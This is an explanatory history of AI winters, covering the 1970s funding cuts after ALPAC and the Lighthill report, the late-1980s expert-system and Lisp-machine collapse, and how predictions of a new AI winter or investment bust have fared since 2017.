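# AI winters: past collapses in AI funding and predictions of another

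## What is an AI winter, and was there one in the 1970s?

An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for artificial intelligence (AI), accompanied by a loss of confidence in the field. The phrase dates from 1984, but writers have since applied it to earlier years too. They now usually count two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and one that began in 1987. A 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* describes a chain reaction in which researchers turn pessimistic, the press follows, funders cut back severely and serious research ends.

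The events in that chain can occur separately. A funding cut happens when a government or a firm pays for less AI research, and it can happen while the programs are still improving. A market crash happens when investors abandon AI companies or customers stop buying from them, whatever the state of the technology. A technical stall happens when AI systems stop gaining abilities at their earlier rate, and funding may or may not fall in response.

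People also speak of a winter when a single approach declines while its rivals prosper. The best-known case is neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what the simplest of these networks cannot compute. For more than a decade afterwards, most of the field's effort went into symbolic AI, which uses rules and logic that people write by hand. In this sense, neural network research could be in a winter in the 1970s regardless of how much funding symbolic AI received.

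### Why early AI was exposed

AI research began with a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Funding increased in 1962, when ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, opened an office for computing. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing, reports that Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, had about $2.3 million a year and put roughly a third of it into AI, with few specific objectives.

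Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes this dependence in more detail in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Its officials chose well-connected groups without formal competitive review. The laboratories needed large, expensive computers and produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential in their first decades, so they had no other group of backers to turn to. In Haigh's account, the health of the field came to depend on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near.

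Some AI researchers made extravagant promises. Herbert Simon, who had built one of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". He also expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Neither had happened by 1985. People in other branches of computing also made extravagant promises in those years, but Haigh points out that those for graphics and databases were eventually exceeded.

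### Machine translation

The first big loss of funding was in machine translation. For about a decade, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded attempts to translate foreign text, mostly Russian science, by computer. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to advise the three agencies. The committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

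The committee defined machine translation as going from a source text to a useful English one with no human translator or editor. By that definition, it wrote, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, Georgetown University's team had tried to produce usable output in 1962 and had needed people to correct it. The corrected versions took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. In a reading test on physics papers, people who read the Air Force system's raw output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. A 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English than the systems of 1964 because its designers had picked simple sentences.

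Corrected machine translation also cost more than human translation. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for it, while contract translators charged $33. There was no shortage of translators either. One government translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

ALPAC put federal spending on machine translation and closely related work at about $20 million over ten years. How much funding the field lost after ALPAC's report is less clear. Haigh writes that American funding dried up. But spending by the Air Force, the largest funder, had gone from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965, so it had already dropped steeply before the report came out. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions with projects in the field. Some work continued, notably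 at Wayne State University, according to a history on the blog of the translation company Pangeanic.

In a supplementary statement, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the agencies had been spending on translation in an average year. He wrote the statement because colleagues feared that officials who read only the report would stop funding this research as well.

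### The Lighthill report

In Britain, a 1973 report damaged a wider range of research. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, commissioned it, although popular accounts often say Parliament did. Lighthill (1973) states in his introduction that the Council's chairman commissioned him, and McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* identifies the chairman as Brian Flowers.

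Sir James Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician, famous for his work on fluids, with no background in AI. He spent two months studying the field and divided it into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to do useful jobs, from reading handwriting to assembling products. Category C covered the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", covered programs and devices that imitate human abilities, such as using language or coordinating hand and eye, without doing a useful job or testing a theory of the brain. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, but very little in B. Because B connected the other two, he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

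Lighthill blamed the disappointments on one general cause, which he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that proves theorems or plans actions has to search through chains of steps. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are a hundred chains of two steps and ten billion chains of ten, so a computer ten times as fast gets only one step further in the same time. Lighthill argued that this growth defeated any program meant to work across a large body of knowledge, and that the programs that succeeded did so because their makers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. He praised DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, for this reason. He found chess discouraging because, after some 25 years of effort, the best programs played like an English county club player, and most of their skill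 came from a scoring formula that people had written.

The hardest case for Lighthill's argument was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which took orders in ordinary English and moved blocks on a simulated table. Lighthill admired it and devoted a postscript to it. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the approach from working in any larger world.

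The Council printed several replies alongside the report. Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work without asking for their opinions. He also objected to how Lighthill described robot research. Aeronautical engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of flight, he wrote, but nobody would describe their science as "building wind-tunnels". He argued that robots were likewise equipment for testing a general theory of intelligence.

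John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, made a similar point in his review. Lighthill's three categories left out what McCarthy considered the main scientific work of AI, studying how to represent information and solve problems, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine. McCarthy also wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" in the usual sense was a device for limiting it. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the field had overlooked the problem, but a weaker one to Lighthill's main point, that nobody had found a general way around it. McCarthy more or less granted that point, writing that some people had been over-optimistic about general-purpose methods, that no fully general way of representing knowledge was yet available, and that AI had so far been "only moderately successful".

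*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), which draws on Lighthill's own papers, concludes that the Council gave "a preliminary steer" to an apparently independent report. Jon Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he may not have needed much steering. The Royal Society's archivist Jon Bushell adds a motive. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, both wanted money for expensive American computers, and the Council seems to have worried about the cost. Haigh goes further, writing that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, a claim that Agar's abstract does not make. Either way, the report is better evidence of what the Council was ready to hear than of what a neutral outsider would have concluded.

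According to Bushell, money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Neither he nor Haigh gives a sum in pounds. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Britain did not attempt another major AI effort until after a meeting in September 1982, which led to an AI section in the government's Alvey Programme for computing.

The kinds of work Lighthill had approved of continued. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an Edinburgh scientist who saw AI mainly as a tool for understanding the mind, largely agreed with the report. He moved to Sussex in 1974 and went on to do important work on computer vision. Edinburgh's troubles had also started before the report. One of its three leading figures had left in 1970, and those who remained were quarrelling over administration and access to computers. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh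 to flourish by sidelining Michie. He had a stake in defending the report, but the letter does confirm that Edinburgh still had an AI group.

### ARPA's new terms

In the United States, the pressure came from Congress. During the Vietnam War, many Americans objected to the military's hold over university science, and the Mansfield Amendment restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The National Research Council dates the amendment to 1969, whereas Haigh says Congress passed a law in 1973 that barred ARPA from work not directly related to military needs. The original restriction does date from 1969. It was section 203 of the military procurement act for fiscal 1970, which became law that November, and it applied to the whole department, including ARPA. Its effect on AI built up more gradually, which may be why the later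 date is still used.

ARPA's managers were becoming stricter at the same time. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own line in the budget, which brought scrutiny, interim reports and demands for tangible results. The agency also added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill report then prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel on DARPA's AI work, and money moved from robotics to research with a stated military mission. This hurt SRI, a Californian institute that had committed itself heavily to robots. Haigh, however, thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one laboratory had any effect outside Britain.

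Speech research was the most visible casualty. In 1971 Roberts started a programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words from a limited number of people in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years, with a second five years to follow, so the first phase cost about three-quarters as much as a decade of machine translation research had.

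At the end of the five years, HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled in advance how to run the tests, and some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed. The agency dropped the second phase.

Speech recognition technology continued to advance after that decision. IBM kept investing in it. A statistical method that James Baker had tried at Carnegie Mellon during the programme later became the basis of Dragon Systems, which was selling the leading dictation software by the late 1990s. DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984.

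### The case against a first winter

Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. His best evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the ACM, the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the supposed winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age.

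This evidence rules out a shrinking field but not a funding cut, because an engineer with a passing interest in AI could join SIGART without anyone paying for a laboratory. Haigh writes that any slowdown at DARPA would have hurt most at the handful of elite sites, and that people from those sites gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. If he is right, later writers may have taken a true account of a few laboratories for the history of the whole field.

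The National Research Council judged that the flow of ARPA money for AI to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much" in the 1970s, although the demands attached to it grew. Yearly figures for ARPA's AI spending in that decade would test this judgement, but the council tabulated federal AI funding by year only for 1984 to 1988.

A DARPA official said much the same in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the transcript of a panel at that year's American AI conference, where an audience member asked whether the new speech programme would end like the old one. Ron Ohlander of DARPA replied that politics had ended the earlier work, because people at the agency wanted to do new things, and that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". Ohlander had not been at DARPA when the earlier work ended and was repeating what others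 had told him. He was also there to reassure people about the agency's funding. Still, the National Research Council reached the same conclusion, partly from interviews with the heads of AI laboratories, who had good reason to remember a collapse if there had been one.

The label seems to fit Britain better than the United States. In Britain, basic research lost its funding and its standing for most of a decade. American researchers lost particular programmes in translation, speech and robotics, and worked under stricter terms, but nobody has shown that total funding fell for long. Neither country had much of an AI market to crash. Lighthill was at least half right about the technology, since the general-purpose problem solvers did stall. The narrow programs full of specialist knowledge, which he had held up as the exception, kept improving. Stanford researchers followed DENDRAL with MYCIN,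 a program begun in 1972 that helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and by the end of the decade companies were starting to take an interest.

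## Where did the term come from, and what collapsed after 1987?

Around 1980, companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. In *The State of the Art*, the science writer George Johnson (1984) quotes a typical rule from the expert system MYCIN: if a patient has a certain kind of blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is "suggestive evidence" that the bacteria are *bacteroides*. A computer could chain a few hundred such rules into a diagnosis.

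Haigh explains how people built these systems in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), another of his columns in Communications of the ACM. The Stanford team took the medical rules out of MYCIN and kept the reasoning part, so that others could add rules for other subjects. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer followed the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

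### XCON and the boom

XCON, a program at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), was the example in almost every textbook and magazine article. DEC had to turn each customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a full specification for the factory. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried to write a conventional program to do this and failed, then invited John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to write one with AI methods. His program, first called R1, started with 480 rules. When a rule's conditions matched the current state of the order, the program applied it and added something to the specification, repeating this until the specification was complete. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy.

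The $40 million that XCON is said to have saved DEC was almost certainly an annual figure, though popular accounts often give it as a six-year total. Haigh writes that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system, and a University of Auckland text also gives about $40 million a year as DEC's claim. Middlesex University has a lower estimate of $25 million a year, but even at that rate DEC would have passed $40 million in less than two years. The higher figure may be generous, because it came from DEC, which was proud of the program.

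Investors and large companies followed. Johnson reports that *Business Week* counted about forty AI companies in 1984, and that General Motors paid $3 million for just over a tenth of one of them, Feigenbaum's Teknowledge. American universities were producing only 25 to 30 PhDs in AI a year, so an engineer who had built a couple of expert systems could earn $70,000 to $90,000, and the head of a group as much as $100,000.

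Governments also spent heavily, largely because of Japan. In the early 1980s the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. Johnson put its cost at half a billion dollars, while other accounts say $850 million. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national programme. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. Britain's Alvey Programme and the European research programme ESPRIT began in the same years.

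### The 1984 panel

About 800 people attended the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1980. More than 3,000 came to the 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, and two-thirds of them were not from universities. The closing session was a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI – Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?"

Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the discussion, began with the "deep unease" he saw among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. In the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, he asks the audience to imagine the worst case five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative has collapsed because its vehicles "fail to roll". The Fifth Generation has come to nothing, and the Japanese government has left computing. Every startup has failed, the big companies have lost interest, nobody can get money for anything related to AI,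 and researchers are hurriedly renaming their projects. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think the scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

So the phrase was already in circulation, and who coined it is unknown. The usual story credits Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. The 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* says they delivered the warning at the meeting, and *AI Winter*, a 2021 entry in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, credits them with the term. Schank, a Yale professor, was on the panel and was alarmed, but he spoke of "doomsday" and "dark ages" and never used the word "winter". Minsky was not among the speakers. The transcript mentions him once, when the journalist Mitchell Waldrop recalls meeting him at a different event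 that week. It leaves most questioners from the floor anonymous but names John McCarthy, so it would probably have named Minsky too if he had asked a question. Minsky was at the conference, where Johnson describes him teaching a tutorial, and this may be why later accounts include him.

The panelists also did not describe the often-quoted chain reaction from researchers' pessimism to the end of research. The 2021 encyclopedia entry attributes it to Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher, and writers who repeat it usually cite page 203 of his 1993 history of the field. It is probably Crevier's own summary. If so, it was written after the collapse and is not evidence that anyone predicted the sequence.

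The panellists disagreed about where the danger lay. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about big business. He said companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject, and those groups would disappoint. Company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and government funding would disappear too. He also thought the boom was already damaging research, because universities could not compete with industry for people. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for scientific research than there were researchers to spend it on.

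John McDermott, who wrote XCON, doubted that disappointment would end funding. He listed false beliefs that customers might hold, such as that AI systems were easy to build or never made mistakes, and argued that customers who learned otherwise would simply be better informed. An audience member then asked him to name expert systems that had succeeded in the past five years, other than XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several, but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved. He had first-hand knowledge only of DEC's, which was little evidence for an industry of forty companies.

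Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems "in the not too distant future". He also expected government funding to hold steady and probably grow. In his years at a naval procurement command, practically every computing project had run into trouble, and the government had kept buying because enough of them worked in the end.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting. He compared AI to biotechnology, where companies had outlived extravagant claims by going back to solid research. He said that writing good rules took a talent for analysing knowledge that was hard to teach, and that AI would be blamed when people without that talent failed. His nightmare was a DARPA bureaucrat going through the projects one by one and stamping each "Failure".

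### Lisp machines

The makers of Lisp machines collapsed first. Any computer could run Lisp, the main language of American AI research, but large Lisp programs ran slowly on shared mainframes. In 1973 programmers at MIT began to design a single-user computer with hardware suited to Lisp. In 1980 they formed two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Xerox and Texas Instruments later entered the market.

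By 1987 ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun, using software from suppliers such as Lucid, could run Lisp about as well as specialized Lisp machines for less money. Customers had little reason to buy the specialized machines, and the market for them collapsed. Writers usually put that market at half a billion dollars. The crash came from better technology, since a laboratory that gave up its Lisp machine could still run the same kind of program. But cheaper hardware may not be the whole explanation, because Lucid also went out of business a few years later.

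### Expert systems

Expert systems were flawed because they had no common sense. MYCIN, for example, had rules about infections but no model of the human body. Johnson illustrates the problem with a program that contains the rule "All birds can fly". It needs more rules for birds with broken wings, newborn birds, birds in tiny boxes and dead birds, and no team of programmers could list every exception. An expert system could do well within its subject, but an unusual case could produce an absurd answer.

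The rules also needed constant upkeep, so companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire scarce experts of another kind to maintain it. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. His source is *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by members of DEC's team. The retrospective cites a 1987 conference paper on "coping with the problems of a very large rulebase".

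DEC could probably afford these salaries. Even at $100,000 each, the top salary of 1984, 59 people would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the savings DEC claimed. But few companies had a problem as large and repetitive as configuring VAX computers, and salaries could easily use up a smaller saving.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted. Startups with close ties to universities sold them, and their inventors won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yet the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Haigh attributes the difference to the skills that customers had to build for themselves. A database program could also serve almost any company's records, whereas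 each new expert system needed a new set of rules. The comparison suggests that hype alone does not cause a crash, since databases had plenty of hype too.

### DARPA and Japan

At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up the self-driving land vehicle meant to be the showpiece of the Strategic Computing Initiative. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding sharply. He wanted DARPA to pick out the most promising technologies, and he did not think AI was one of them. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed, according to Haigh. DARPA redirected its computing money towards high-performance machines for numerical work.

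The initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, and its results were better than the cut suggests. Speech recognition progressed well. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab project, which DARPA had also funded, laid foundations for later self-driving vehicles. A logistics planner called DART went into service in 1991 for the Gulf War, and DARPA said that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI. The cut therefore reflected a judgement about which field to fund next at least as much as a record of failure.

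Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992, after its planned decade, without meeting its main goals. Its computers could not hold a conversation, interpret pictures or reason as people do. The project had similar ambitions to the Strategic Computing Initiative, and both were based on the belief that existing AI methods mainly needed faster hardware. Chandrasekaran had warned the Austin audience against this belief, that running 30,000 rules at high speed would be enough.

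### How the scenario compares with the outcome

Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s McDermott's apocalypse was happening "just as described". That is largely right about industry and DARPA. The vehicle had failed to roll within four years, most of the Lisp companies were gone by the early 1990s, and Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the business. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and kept falling until about 1999. In the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common a phrase in English-language books as "artificial intelligence", but the use of both then fell, and "expert systems" fell faster.

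Other parts of the scenario did not come true. The Japanese government did not pull out at once. Some companies survived by changing what they sold. One was IntelliCorp, another of Feigenbaum's companies, which moved its main product from Lisp to a more widely used language. Universities did not abandon AI. In *Between the Booms* (2024), the next column in his series, Haigh reports that grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for students and young researchers. But he has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. In 1991 the ACM's model curriculum listed AI and robotics among the ten subjects every computer science student should cover.

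Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout but was wrong about government money, which his own agency cut three years later. John McDermott was too optimistic about disappointed customers. Schank was right that corporate AI groups would disappoint their employers, but there is little sign that company presidents then turned the Pentagon against AI, and the best-documented decision to cut funding came from inside DARPA.

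The collapse may also have been less international than the usual histories imply. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Garvey (2018) complains in *Broken Promises* that most histories of AI come from insiders with a narrowly American perspective. There could therefore be other exceptions that nobody has written up in English.

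### Dropping the name

The renaming in McDermott's scenario had begun before he described it. Near the end of the session, an employee of one of the fifty largest American companies told the panel that the company's four-person AI group knew very little AI and admitted it. The group now spoke of "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems", and the employee added, "We're trying to drop the term 'AI.'" The aim was to keep expectations down. Schank said he would feel more comfortable if the company called the four smart programmers working on hard problems.

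After the crash, renaming AI techniques became common. In the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea, automating a process by applying written rules, as "business logic", and similar rules became central to network security. The technique had hardly changed and the old label no longer brought in money, so the motive for renaming it was plainly commercial.

"Machine learning" covers programs that learn from data, including neural networks, and by the 2000s many researchers preferred this name to "AI". Haigh accepts that the winter had stigmatised the older term. But he cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that people working on pattern recognition had formed a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools. IBM's researchers did not regard their statistical work on speech as AI even in the 1970s, when the term was still respectable, so the stigma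 of a later crash cannot explain their view.

Mainstream AI had also shut these researchers out. The leading textbooks of the 1980s dealt only with symbolic AI, and Elaine Rich's, published in 1983, dismissed learning with random networks in two sentences. David Rumelhart was working in a psychology department in 1986 when he, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential method for training networks with several layers. The main conference for neural networks started the following year, outside the AI societies, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the American AI conference. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers, but few were interested. By then they had little need for the older field's conferences, and the stigma gave them another reason to keep their own name.

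## How have predictions of a new AI winter fared since 2017?

By 2017 neural networks dominated AI, though the textbooks of the 1980s had barely mentioned them. This dominance dates from 2012, when AlexNet, a network with many layers, set a new standard for recognising photographs. Researchers call the use of such networks deep learning, and companies were soon spending billions of dollars to hire people who understood it. In 2018 two critics warned that the boom could end in a winter. Neither gave a date or said how far funding would have to fall, so their forecasts are hard to score, but both gave reasons that can be checked against later events.

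### Two warnings in 2018

In January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He traced most of them to neural networks' failure on cases that didn't resemble their training examples. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks correctly copied some new even numbers but turned 15 into 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the training had never required a final 1. Newer systems were also fragile. When two researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen programs fell from 75 to 36 percent.

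Marcus warned that a winter could follow if driverless cars proved unsafe, or never became fully autonomous after so many promises. He thought customers' disappointment could then lead to "a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding" for the whole field. His precedent was the Lighthill report, which he believed had devastated the field in the 1970s.

Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) lists the promised dates for autonomous vehicles: 2018 from Tesla, 2019 from General Motors and 2021 from Ford. All three companies missed them, but AI funding continued. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus himself complained that almost all research investment had moved towards deep learning. Driverless cars were only one use of deep learning, so their delay probably mattered less to funders than he had expected.

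Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, was more certain. In *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018), published on 28 May 2018, he compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen but impossible to time. He was "pretty positive" that an AI winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later".

Some of his evidence was thin. In the version that VentureBeat (2018) republished as *The AI winter is well on its way*, he counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, which fell from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018. His argument about scale was better. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Some models of 2018 probably had a thousand times as many, but he doubted that they were even a hundred times as capable. Image recognition had stopped gaining much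 from extra computing power. The programs that used the most computing power played games such as Go, where a computer can generate as much practice data as it needs. He saw no comparable supply of data for real-world tasks. He also pointed to an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

Piekniewski predicted a technical stall and thought corporate interest was already declining. In *AI winter addendum* (2018), he wrote that the hype was "cracking" rather than fading. By October, in *AI winter – update*, he reported almost 250,000 views for the original post. He treated its popularity as near proof that something was wrong, though it was better evidence that people in the field were nervous.

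One reply came in 2019 from DeepLearning.AI, an education company that Ng had founded. *AI Winter Sets In* acknowledged that DeepMind, an AI laboratory, had cost its parent company Alphabet $570 million, and that some observers feared a wider loss of confidence. But it found "little sign of impending winter", partly because AI was generating significant revenue. This conclusion was correct, although DeepLearning.AI had an interest in reaching it because it sells courses in deep learning.

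Piekniewski's argument about scale failed because language models could learn from the enormous supply of human writing on the internet and did not need a simulated world to practise in. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that these models kept getting better at predicting words as they grew and trained on more data.

### Did deep learning hit a wall?

Systems of this kind are now called large language models (LLMs). The best known in March 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3. In an essay for Nautilus that month, Marcus disputed the idea that larger versions would lead to real intelligence. Kaplan's team had measured how well models predicted words, which Marcus considered a poor measure of comprehension. He also argued that the team's "scaling laws" were only observed trends, which could stop at any time, and cited DeepMind research suggesting that larger models were already gaining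 less in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus and a colleague had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

In the essay, Marcus predicted a stall only in deep learning. He wanted researchers to combine it with symbolic AI, and because some had started to, he felt optimistic about the field for the first time in forty years. His best evidence was a 2021 NetHack competition, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one. NetHack is a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time.

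If Marcus meant that deep learning systems would soon stop becoming more useful, he was wrong. As a reader of his newsletter pointed out, OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it was a significant advance on GPT-3. The Remote Labor Index is a more demanding test, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, however, which supports Marcus's complaint about reliability.

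Marcus now defends a narrower claim. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. By September 2026 he was arguing that pure scaling had stopped producing gains in about 2024. *“AI空头”思考*, by 龙玥 (Long Yue), summarises a podcast discussion in which he attributes the gains since then to tools in the symbolic tradition, such as programs that let a model write and run code.

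Marcus deserves some credit for recommending hybrids when they were unfashionable, and today's agents do rely on ordinary software. But a neural network still writes the code and decides when to run it. His definition of a hybrid is also so broad that almost any successful system would support his view. In 2022 he already counted AlphaGo and DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold2 as hybrids. Investors and customers have little reason to care which half of a hybrid produced an improvement, so a limit on pure scaling would not be enough to cause a winter.

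### From a stall to a bust

In August 2023 Marcus began to make a different prediction, of a market crash. This could happen even if the models kept improving. He argued that every company was training similar models on similar data, so none would have a "moat", a technical advantage that rivals could not copy. OpenAI would lose its lead, the companies would cut prices to compete, and profits would be scarce. He also expected the models' unreliability to limit what customers would pay for.

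Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that most of the prediction came true, and he is largely right. He says the price of using a model has fallen at least a thousandfold in two or three years. OpenAI has lost its lead. In Anthropic's November results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 21 percent of the freelance projects, half as many as Claude Fable 5.2. Profits are still scarce. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) quotes a market analyst on the tension between AI's potential and its negative cash flow.

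His timing was worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported a sell-off that took $1 trillion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In October 2025, Marcus suggested that the release might have been when the bubble began to burst (Zuckerman, 2025, *Govern or Be Governed*). The month before, he had called the excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". That was a good call on Oracle, whose shares have since fallen by about 61 percent. But Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, did not reach its highest share price until 6 October 2026, more than a year after he said this.

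Marcus has also made forecasts that could not be proved wrong. In one undated post, he expected "the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later", either suddenly or as "a slow fizzle".

On 16 November 2026, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus wrote that the bubble finally seemed to have popped. He gave two main reasons: AI companies still had no lasting advantage over their competitors, and Nvidia, which he calls the "bank" of the boom, was unlikely to keep financing it. Three days earlier he had allowed that the models might be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested, which is a much weaker claim than that progress has hit a wall. Econofact calls this kind of collapse a "profitability bust", in which the economic gains are real but investors cannot capture enough of them as profit. Many internet companies failed this way after 2000, while others, such as Google, later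 found ways to make money from the same technology.

### The bubble warnings of 2026

Many investors and economists had reached similar conclusions without any view on deep learning. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) defines a bubble as a rise in inflation-adjusted prices to two standard deviations above their long-term trend. By that measure, the whole American stock market had been in a bubble for some time, and Grantham expected prices to return to their historic level "sooner or later". His firm had studied more than 300 such episodes and found only a few in which the world had really changed and the higher prices were justified.

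The investor Ruchir Sharma looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, over-ownership, over-investment and too much debt. According to his argument as printed in Times Ascent (2025), prices in the great bubbles of the past rose tenfold after inflation within 10 to 15 years, and American technology shares had recently reached that mark. He expected the boom to continue for as long as money stayed easy to borrow, but that condition has weakened. By early December 2026 the US government was paying about 5 percent to borrow for ten years, and according to Inquisitr, most observers expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates on 9 December.

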